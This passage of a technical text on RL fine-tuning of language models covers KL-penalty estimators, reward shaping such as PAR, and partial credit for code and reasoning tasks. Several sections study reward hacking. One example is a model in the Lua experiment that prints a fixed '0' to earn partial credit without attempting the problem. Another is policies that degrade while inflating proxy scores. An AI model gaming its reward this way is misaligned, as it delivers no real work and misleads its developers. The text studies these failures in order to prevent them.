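KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

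The average runs over responses from the policy.

### From token penalties to a divergence over responses

The objective contains one score and one divergence for the whole response. The software places the score at the last token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, but spreads the divergence over all tokens. Each token receives the reward

−β log(π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)).

By the chain rule of probability, the log-ratio for the whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens:

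log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = Σₜ log(π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)).

Suppose a response has two tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.8. The log-ratios are 0.693 and −0.288, which sum to 0.405. The whole response has a probability of 0.30 under the policy and 0.20 under the reference model. The ratio of these is 1.5, and its log is also 0.405.

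The sums agree for every response, so they also agree on average, and that average is the divergence over whole responses. Splitting the penalty among tokens therefore adds no error, as long as training does not discount later rewards.

Unlike potential-based shaping, the penalty is meant to change which policy is best. The best policy for this objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

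For example, take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with scores of 1 and 0. The best policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99.995% of the time with β = 0.1.

### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the software estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared several ways of doing this. Write u for the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The three common estimators are

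- k1 = −log u
- k2 = ½(log u)²
- k3 = u − 1 − log u.

The table applies them to a choice between two tokens, A and B.

| Token | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average | | | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.549 | 0.079 | 0.049 |

On average, k1 and k3 equal the true divergence of 0.144, and k2 is a little too high. k1 is by far the noisiest and can be negative for a single token, although a divergence is never negative. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. This term averages zero because the reference model's probabilities sum to 1, and it cancels most of the noise in k1.

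Another way to remove noise is to average over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the sampled one. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes an estimator that does this. In the example, it would give 0.144 whichever token the policy sampled.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of the KL divergence can still have the wrong gradient. GRPO's penalty uses the k3 estimator. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such estimators are chosen for how well they estimate the divergence's value, although the penalty's purpose is to supply a gradient.

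The software can use an estimator k in two places. If k is in the reward, the software treats it as a fixed number and multiplies it by ∇log π, as it does with any other reward. If k is in the loss, which is the quantity that the software minimises directly, the software differentiates k itself. The correct gradient generally needs both parts, because changing the parameters changes both the value of k and how often each token occurs:

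∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π].

The loss supplies only the first part, while the reward supplies only the second. The effect on each estimator follows from a short calculation that assumes the responses come from the current policy.

For k1, the derivative is ∇k1 = ∇log π, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline's contribution to the gradient does. Adding k1 to the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty. The gradient is correct when k1 is in the reward, because the first part of the gradient, which is left out there, is zero.

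The gradient of k2 is ∇k2 = k1 ∇log π, which is the same term k1 contributes when it is in the reward. Using k2 in the loss therefore gives the intended gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence.

For k3, the derivative is ∇k3 = (1 − u)∇log π. The first term averages zero, and the second becomes an average over the reference model:

−E[u ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π).

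This is the gradient of the reversed divergence, with the two models in each other's place.

The next table shows these gradients for tokens A and B. As in the earlier example of bias and variance, the policy has one parameter θ, and ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| Estimator and place | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | | | 0.275 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.275 |
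| k1 in the loss | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.347 | 0.203 | 0.275 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.097 | −0.047 | 0.025 |

The last row, k3 in the reward, is the worst of the non-zero ones. It gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of the reversed KL divergence. The two nearly cancel when the models are similar, and the result can have the wrong sign. If the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, k3 is 0.016 for A and 0.027 for B. The penalty is larger for B, which the policy already chooses too rarely, so the update moves the policy further from the reference model.

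In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) call the restraining effect of k3 in the loss incidental. Multiplying the term u − 1 by any number λ would keep the estimate of the divergence right on average, but the estimate's gradient in the loss would be λ times the reversed gradient. With λ = 0, the estimator is k1 and the penalty disappears.

### When the reversed divergence matters

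Both divergences are smallest when the policy equals the reference model, but they produce different policies when combined with the score. In the example with scores of 1 and 0, the reversed divergence puts 71% of the probability on the better response when β = 1, close to the 73% under the intended divergence. When β = 0.1, it puts 95.2% on the better response, compared with 99.995% under the intended one. The worse response keeps nearly 5% because the reversed divergence heavily penalises the policy for giving very little probability to anything the reference model would write.

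Tang and Munos found the same pattern in training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with an answer check. Putting k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at a given divergence as using the correct gradient. They suggest that this was because the policy had stayed so close to the reference model that the two divergences were nearly equal. They then trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model, with the divergence as the only objective. The two models started far apart, and the correct gradient reduced the divergence while k3 in the loss made little progress.

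The second experiment also showed a problem that affects all penalties in the loss when the software differentiates each token's estimate separately. Suppose the first token selects one of two topics, and the policy and the reference model give each topic the same probability, so the first token's log-ratio is zero. If the policy has drifted much further from the reference model on one topic than on the other, the correct gradient makes that topic less likely, because choosing it leads to larger penalties later. Differentiating token by token misses this effect. With k1 in the reward, each token's weight includes the later penalties, just as it includes the later rewards. Tang and Munos found that gradients that include these later effects reduced the divergence faster.

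### Experiments on stability

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with k1 and k3 in each place and β between 0.05 and 1. They rewarded correct answers instead of using a preference score, so the experiments isolate the effect of the penalty.

| Estimator and place | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
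| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Reversed divergence, token by token | Stable |

k1 in the loss should have matched training without a penalty, since it averages zero. In the runs that stayed stable it did, and Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise destabilised the others.

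k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss, the other stable choice. With β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in the training data. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. This comparison alone does not show whether the bias or some other property of k3 caused the difference, but a further test suggests the bias did. When Shah and colleagues put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes its gradient correct, the results were also better than with k3 in the loss alone.

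Stability may also depend on whether the estimator is applied to tokens or to whole responses. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested the estimators in the loss for language models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. With k1, the estimated divergence became strongly negative and the gradient norm grew uncontrollably. k3 was also unstable, and only k2 trained smoothly. k3 probably failed because the ratio u can become very large over a whole response. If the reference model's log-probability exceeds the policy's by 0.05 per token, u is 1.05 for one token but e¹⁰, about 22,000, for a 200-token response.

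### The corrected estimate in DeepSeek-V3.2

A single token can cause the same problem. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.1. Then u = 100, and k3 in the loss weights the token's gradient by 1 − u = −99. The correct weight is the log-ratio, −4.6. The policy rarely samples such a token, but one occurrence can dominate an update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model, attributes noisy updates and unstable training to these unbounded weights.

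DeepSeek's remedy is to multiply k3 by the token's importance ratio ρ. The software differentiates the product:

∇(ρ k3) = ρ(k3 + 1 − u)∇log π = ρ k1 ∇log π.

For token A in the earlier example, with ρ = 1, the weight becomes 0.193 + 0.5 = 0.693, which is k1. The ratio corrects for responses from an older policy, and its gradient supplies the part of the formula that the loss leaves out. Including the ratio therefore changes the gradient even when the responses are new and every ratio equals 1, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) had already identified the missing weight as an error in GRPO's penalty.

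The correction makes the gradient right for each token's own divergence. It does not add the token's effect on later divergences, so the gradient for the whole response is still incomplete.

### How strong the penalty should be

The first work on RLHF for language models adjusted β during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the developers chose a target divergence, and the software raised β when the policy's divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Most developers now use a small constant β, and many who train on answer checks use no penalty. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a smaller β also generally gave higher accuracy, and results on predicting the inputs and outputs of code were best without a penalty. The penalty helped when the responses came from much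 older versions of the policy, since training on them without it was sometimes unstable.

Checking answers leaves fewer errors to exploit than scoring them with a learned preference model, which is probably why these developers can do without the penalty. Their results are therefore weak evidence for dropping it in RLHF.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) keeps the penalty but measures it from the policy that generated the responses instead of from a fixed reference model. This limits how far each update moves the policy, which can steady training, but it does not limit how far the policy moves from the original model over many updates. If every update reached its optimum exactly and the scores stayed the same, ten updates would have the same effect as one update with a tenth of the β.

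### Over-optimisation of the reward model

Even an exact penalty does not remove the error in the reward model's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this error in a synthetic setting, where a "gold-standard" reward model replaced human judges and labelled the data for a second reward model, the proxy. Gao et al. trained policies on the proxy and compared its scores with the gold scores. As the policy moved away from the initial model, the gold score rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the initial rise as proportional to the square root of the divergence between the policy and the initial model.

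The penalty did not fix this. At a given divergence, it allowed a higher proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In that setting, the penalty worked like stopping training earlier, because it limited how far the policy moved along the gold-score curve without changing the curve. A stronger penalty can still give a better final model if the run would otherwise have continued past the peak.

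The form of the score adds to the problem. Reward models usually learn from the assumption that people prefer response y to response y' with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. A lead of 5 points means that the reward model expects people to prefer the first response 99.3% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means 99.995%. The second response is hardly better than the first by this measure, but its raw reward is twice as high. Training on the raw score therefore gives the policy as much reason to go from 5 to 10 as from 0 to 5, in a range where the reward model has seen few examples.

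### Centring and bounding the score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, train on the preference probability instead. In their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), the reference model also answers the prompt, and the reward is

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of the reference model's answer. They average this over ten reference answers by default, but one worked about as well.

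Subtracting r_ref centres the score, which matters because the sigmoid is steepest at zero. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its centred scores start near zero and small improvements clearly raise the reward. A response that scores the same as the reference answer gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores a point higher gets 0.73, and no response can get more than 1. Without the sigmoid, subtracting r_ref would only change the baseline, because r_ref does not depend on the policy's response.

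The sigmoid changes the objective from the average score to the average chance of beating the reference answer. Suppose one policy always scores 1 point above the reference answer, while another scores 6 points above it half the time and 2 points below it otherwise. The second policy has a higher average score (2 points above the reference, compared with 1) but a lower average shaped reward (0.56, compared with 0.73).

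The sigmoid also makes the penalty relatively stronger. Its slope never exceeds one quarter, so it shrinks differences in score to at most a quarter of their size while β stays the same. Suppose the reference model writes a particular nonsense response once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 3 points above everything else. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes the nonsense almost every time under the raw score, but only about once in 11,000 responses under the shaped score.

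Fu, Zhao and colleagues used a β of only 0.005 in their main experiments. With such a weak penalty, the best policy under either reward would mostly produce the nonsense, so the sigmoid can only delay reward hacking. They also describe their results as a delay.

### Results of PAR

The main comparison used PPO to train Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ranked responses. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. The table gives results after one pass through the data. The win rate compares the trained model with the model before reinforcement learning, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and correcting for length. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

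| Method | Treatment of the score | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Ordinary PPO | None | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Meanstd | Standardised with the running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clip | Cut off one deviation from the running mean | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| LSC | Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
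| Minmax | Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training with ordinary PPO severely degraded the model's output. When asked for slides on computer chips in aerospace, one trained model produced an incoherent string of technical and poetic words. In a later experiment, a model that was asked to compare the cost of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas wrote at length about beaches without comparing the costs.

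Clip gave no protection even though it limits the reward at every moment. This may be because its limits depend on the running mean, so they can rise with the scores. PAR's scale stays fixed to the reference answers. When Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rate fell with Minmax but stayed high with PAR.

The gap in the table overstates how much PAR improves the best model a run can produce, because the table compares models at the end of training. Ordinary PPO had better checkpoints before it collapsed, and Fu, Zhao and colleagues say that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. PAR's main benefit is that developers do not have to stop training at exactly the right time.

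They explain the benefit mainly by the difficulty PPO's critic has in predicting very large rewards. Their theorem bounds the variance of the discounted return by 1/(1 − γ)². With their discount factor of 0.999, this bound is one million, which is too loose to explain much. The range of the shaped score gives a more useful bound, since a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

Further runs on HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues, only partly fit the explanation. With PPO, the raw score led to collapses on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and PAR prevented both collapses. With GRPO, which has no critic, PAR made less difference. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with PAR.

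GRPO's normalisation could also explain the smaller effect. Suppose two responses have centred scores of 4 and 5. PAR shrinks the difference between them from 1 to 0.011, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are −1 and 1 with or without PAR. The division therefore removes much of PAR's compression, whether or not training uses a critic. Running GRPO without the division would help to separate the two explanations.

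### The cost of a bounded score

A bounded reward distinguishes less among very good responses. Going from 0 to 1 point above the reference answer raises it by 0.231, but going from 4 to 5 raises it by 0.011. Rewards that differ so little also give a weak gradient, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves for RLHF with a divergence penalty.

How much this matters depends on whether the reward model can tell very good responses apart. In Fu, Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the shaped score matched the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 up to about 0.8, or a raw-score lead of 1.4 points. Above that, the score was a less reliable guide to quality, so the sigmoid mostly suppressed unreliable distinctions. With a more accurate reward model, it would suppress more useful ones. On Qwen3-4B-Base, where neither reward led to lasting reward hacking, GRPO ended with a win rate of about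 84% with the raw score and 81% with PAR. This is a single small difference, but it is in the direction one would expect if the sigmoid removes some useful information.

Bounding also helps when developers add several scores together, and the log-sigmoid in LSC comes from work on this problem. Suppose one response has centred scores of 10 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another has 2 for both. The raw totals are 7 and 4, so the harmful response ranks higher. With log σ, the totals are −3.05 and −0.25, and the second response ranks higher. Log σ has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit, so a very high score on one quality cannot make up for a bad score on another. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classes such transformations as bounded, centred rewards with diminishing returns.

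Other methods try to correct the reward model's errors instead of limiting their effect. In the UltraFeedback comparison, averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%, well above ordinary PPO but below PAR. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers the reward for responses whose internal representations are unusual compared with those from the model before reinforcement learning, because the reward model's scores are least certain for such responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds the score from a few non-negative factors and accounts for their uncertainty. On a difficult set of comparisons, this reduced the correlation between score and response length from 0.488 to 0.123. Its scores also stayed closer to a gold reward model's as selecting from more responses increased the divergence.

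## Partial credit on tasks with checkable answers

A pass-or-fail check gives a near miss the same score as nonsense. Many developers therefore use a graded score, such as the share of unit tests a program passes or the number of edits needed to turn a response into the target text. The goal is still complete success, but a graded score also rewards responses that fail.

### Prompts with almost no gradient

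Sampling larger groups does not fully solve the problem of groups with identical rewards, because the exact gradient is also small for prompts that tend to produce such groups. With the expected reward V as the baseline, the exact gradient is E[(R − V)∇log π], which is close to zero if nearly all the likely responses earn about the same reward.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound on the length of this gradient:

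‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lcσ^(2/3),

where L is the length of the response in tokens, c limits how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the policy. The average reward does not appear in the bound. A prompt that the model always fails therefore has as little gradient as one that it always solves.

Razin and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-2 and T5, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied. One of these datasets, ToTTo, asks for a sentence describing a table, and the untrained model often just continued the text.

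Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these prompts very little. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial σ and the change in its average reward was 0.48 after reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 after supervised training on example answers. A higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and an entropy bonus did not solve the problem, but a short phase of supervised training beforehand helped. On some datasets, using 1% of the prompts for this phase gave 96% of the reward from using all of them.

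Another remedy is to leave out prompts whose sampled answers all receive the same reward. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system, based on GRPO, that does this through dynamic sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that groups with identical rewards shrink the batch gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. Dynamic sampling avoids this, but the model then learns nothing from the problems it always fails. Partial credit is an attempt to use those problems for training.

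### Accurate scores that vary too little

The same problem can affect a reward model that ranks every response correctly. If it scores the best response 0.501 and the worst 0.500, the gradient is tiny. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. Dividing the variance by eight doubles this minimum time.

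The paper's main experiment used a large reward model in place of human judgement to supply the true reward. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on this true reward, on five learned approximations of it, and on a version that kept the ranking but compressed the differences. The table shows four of the seven, all on a common scale. Accuracy is how often the reward correctly ranks a pair of the model's own responses.

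| Reward | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, highest variance | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, lowest variance | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. For about the first two passes through the data, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

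The advantage of the learned rewards was temporary. With longer training, their gains levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

The effect also depends on the training method. These runs used RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would undo an even compression of the scores, just as it undoes much of PAR's compression.

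### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Partial credit can slow learning, even though these results seem to favour it because it usually increases the variance of the reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show why in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They define the true reward as 1 for complete success and 0 for everything else, so giving half a point to a partly right response is an error in the reward. They ask how different errors affect the growth of the true reward.

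Their theory makes three simplifications. It covers a single prompt, it assumes exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and it uses a linear softmax policy. In such a policy, each output y has a fixed feature vector φ(y). Its logit is the inner product of φ(y) with the parameters, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of the logit. With very small training steps, the logit changes at the rate

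π(y)A(y)‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z)A(z)φ(z)·φ(y),

where the sum runs over all other outputs z, and A is an output's reward minus the current average. The first term is the output's own contribution. The second is the effect of the other outputs, which depends on how similar their features are.

An error is benign if it barely affects training. An incorrect reward is usually benign if it is below the initial average, because the output loses probability anyway. Errors on very unlikely outputs are also benign for a limited time, since π(y) multiplies their contribution. The maximum initial probability at which this holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

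Reward hacking is usually caused by a harmful error in which a bad output receives a higher reward than the best one. Shang and colleagues add a second kind of harmful error, in which a bad output receives a reward above the average but below that of the best output. If the bad output also starts out more likely than the best one, the policy can settle on it for a long time.

Giving a middling output too low a reward can speed up learning when the policy is more likely to produce that output than the best one, because the low reward keeps the policy away from it.

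### How half credit can stall learning

Suppose a model can give three outputs with independent logits, so that the second term in the formula is zero and every ‖φ(y)‖² is 1. The output is wrong with probability 0.89, partly right with probability 0.10 and right with probability 0.01. The average reward is 0.06 if the partly right output gets a reward of 0.5, and 0.01 if it gets none.

| Output | Probability | Change in logit with half credit | Change in logit without |
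|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.89 | −0.0534 | −0.0089 |
| Partly right | 0.10 | 0.0440 | −0.0010 |
| Right | 0.01 | 0.0094 | 0.0099 |

With half credit, the partly right output's logit grows about 4.7 times as fast as the right output's. The partly right output has a smaller advantage (0.44 compared with 0.94), but it is ten times as likely to be sampled. Without half credit, only the right output's logit grows.

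At first, half credit still makes the right output more likely, because the wrong one loses so much probability. But by the time the partly right output has a probability of 0.90, the right one has only about 0.016 and is becoming less likely. According to the formula, the right output does eventually reach a probability of one half, but it takes roughly three times as long as it would without half credit.

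Half credit more than triples the initial variance of the reward, from 0.0099 to 0.0314, so low variance at the start does not explain the delay. The variance falls later, when the model gives the partly right output almost every time and there are few other rewards to compare it with.

Shang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let q be the initial probability of the best output. If the middling output gets a middling reward, training takes time at least of order q^(−14/13) to reach near-optimal performance. If it gets the lowest reward instead, training takes time at most of order q^(−1). The difference between the two times grows without limit as q shrinks, but the ratio guaranteed by these bounds grows slowly. For that ratio to grow tenfold, q must fall by a factor of 10¹³.

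The result can change if the outputs are related. Suppose the feature vectors of the right and partly right outputs have an inner product of 0.5, as they might if both use the same method. With half credit, the right output's logit then grows at 0.0094 + 0.5 × 0.044 = 0.0314, more than three times the rate of 0.0094 without it. If the inner product is −0.5 instead, the right output's logit falls with half credit.

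The assumption of exact gradients also leaves out the main benefit of partial credit. A group of eight responses sampled from this model contains no right answer 92% of the time, and without half credit such a group contributes nothing to the gradient. With half credit, all eight rewards are equal only 39% of the time. Shang and colleagues repeated their simulations with sampled gradients and again found that middling outputs delayed learning, but in those simulations the best output started with a probability of at least 5%.

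### Tests with two constraints

Shang and colleagues also tested partial credit on language models. They added two constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave one point only if it met both.

When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct behaved similarly.

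The all-or-nothing reward was less reliable than this comparison suggests. In the main experimental setting, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even with the same random seed because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. Success depended on sampling enough fully correct responses early on. Shang and colleagues used 96 responses per prompt for this model. If 1% of responses are fully correct, a group of 96 has a 62% chance of containing at least one, compared with 8% for a group of eight.

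Some pairs of constraints did not follow this pattern. The model quickly learned both constraints under partial credit even though one was much easier, and in some of these cases the all-or-nothing reward failed. The initial probabilities therefore do not fully predict which reward works better. Shang and colleagues chose the pairs to illustrate typical behaviour, so the tests do not show how often each outcome occurs.

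### Reward-model metrics that allow for harmless errors

The theory also suggests a different way to evaluate reward models for RLHF. Benchmarks usually report ranking accuracy, the share of examples in which the preferred response scores higher than the others. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware version does not count a mistake if all the dispreferred responses score below the average score of the policy's responses.

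Suppose the policy's responses score 0.6 on average, and the reward model gives 0.3 to the preferred response and 0.4 to the other. The usual metric counts this as an error because the preferred response scores lower. The harm-aware metric does not, because the other response is still below average and training would make it less likely. The harm-aware metric can be too lenient, though, since training would also make the preferred response less likely.

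To compare the metrics, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The harm-aware metric usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain was below 0.4 and in some settings negative. Giving more weight to likely responses did not consistently help. The choice of prompts mattered more. All versions of the metric were much less predictive on the public benchmark RewardBench 2 than on the training prompts.

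### The share of unit tests passed

Most programming problems come with many tests, so an obvious form of partial credit is the share of tests a program passes. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this reward with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests. They kept everything else the same, including 16 responses per problem and 768 updates. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

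| Model and method | One attempt, all tests | One attempt, share of tests | 16 attempts, all tests | 16 attempts, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first row's experiment, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage later disappeared. With 16 attempts, the all-or-nothing reward finished about two points ahead in every row. Partial credit also did not help the model solve a different set of problems, since the two GRPO runs with the DeepSeek model had the same outcome on 97% of the training problems. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching to the all-or-nothing reward after 256 updates.

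The graded rewards did vary, and 77.5% of groups with at least two different rewards had three or more. Li and colleagues therefore examined the direction of the updates. They took 392 problems for which the model's group contained no fully correct program, and found a correct one with a stronger model. They then applied one small update from the group and measured whether the correct program became more likely. Its probability hardly changed with partial credit, but rose noticeably when they added a rewritten correct program to the group.

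The updates from individual programs often cancelled each other out. In one problem, the program had to compute, for each entry in a grid, the product of all the other entries modulo 12,345. A brute-force program that multiplied and divided huge integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another used a suitable method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Partial credit made the first kind of program more likely and the second less likely, although the second was closer to a full solution.

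To measure how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 classify the failed programs. They counted a program as helpful if small repairs could fix it, and as harmful if it used the wrong algorithm, relied on guesses about the tests or was too slow. In 57.4% of the problems, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. This figure depends on DeepSeek-R1's judgement, and a program unlike the reference solution may still be a step towards another correct solution. The small change in the probability of the correct program does not depend on the classification.

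Partial credit is riskier when a model can earn it without attempting the task. *Agnostics* (2025), a paper on training models to write code in less common languages, reports an experiment in Lua where a program earned 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for running without crashing but giving a wrong answer. The model often produced a "draft" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", and it ended up scoring lower on full solutions than a comparison model from the same paper.

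The reward made printing "0" a sensible choice for a weak model. Printing "0" earns 0.2 every time, while a serious attempt that succeeds 5% of the time and crashes in half of the remaining cases earns 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.145 on average.

Some researchers still pursue partial credit for code. *Beyond Binary* (2026) also starts from partial success on tests, but explores better ways to convert it into a reward without a learned reward model.

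### Where partial credit worked

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found large benefits from partial credit on two deliberately simple tasks. In the first, the model had to produce a particular film quotation, and partial credit depended on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The second was a single problem from the 2025 AIME competition, and a judge model gave increasing credit for five intermediate results. The researchers varied the model's initial chance of success by first training some copies on the right answer.

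| Task and starting model | Before | Complete success only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | nearly 50% |
| Quotation, copy trained on the answer | 14.0% | 98.7% | lower |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME problem, copy trained on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

Partial credit made the biggest difference when success was rare. With the quotation, it became a disadvantage when the model already succeeded fairly often, probably because a reward based on edit distance is almost as high for a near miss as for the exact text. The quotation has 68 characters, so if the reward falls in proportion to the distance, one wrong character lowers it by only about 1.5%.

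Clay and colleagues also trained copies of the models to avoid the right answer. On the AIME problem, such a copy never reached the final answer with either reward, but with partial credit it learned intermediate results, which raised its average reward to about 0.6. Training and testing used the same problem, so the experiment shows that partial credit can help a model find a rare solution, but not that the model learned to solve other problems.

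In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a more practical task. They removed two to eight paragraphs from a long document and asked the model to put them back in the right order. The reward was the fraction of these paragraphs that the model put in the right place, provided that it used each one exactly once.

Eight paragraphs can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so a random guess is almost never completely right. But it puts one paragraph in the right place on average, and that number varies enough between guesses for the model to learn from partial credit. On RULER, a test of understanding long texts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did about equally well after training with partial credit or an all-or-nothing reward, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M did much worse with the all-or-nothing reward. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made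 training unstable, but they did not test this.

Two conditions help explain why partial credit worked here but not with unit tests. First, complete success must be so rare that an all-or-nothing reward gives the model little to learn from. Second, a higher partial score must usually bring the model closer to complete success. A text with fewer errors is closer to the quotation, and each intermediate result on the AIME problem is part of a solution, but a program that passes 84% of its tests may need a completely different algorithm to pass the rest. Credit for reference reasoning points, which helped most on problems the model almost never solved, fits both conditions.

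Even good partial credit may be worth removing later in training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studies families of programming problems that the starting model fails even after many attempts. Training first gives partial credit, then rewards only complete success. After a long period with almost no reward, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Shang and colleagues cite this as a case where starting with partial credit works better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. The same kind of switch made no difference in Li and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their models already solved enough problems to learn without partial credit.

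### Adding random noise to the reward

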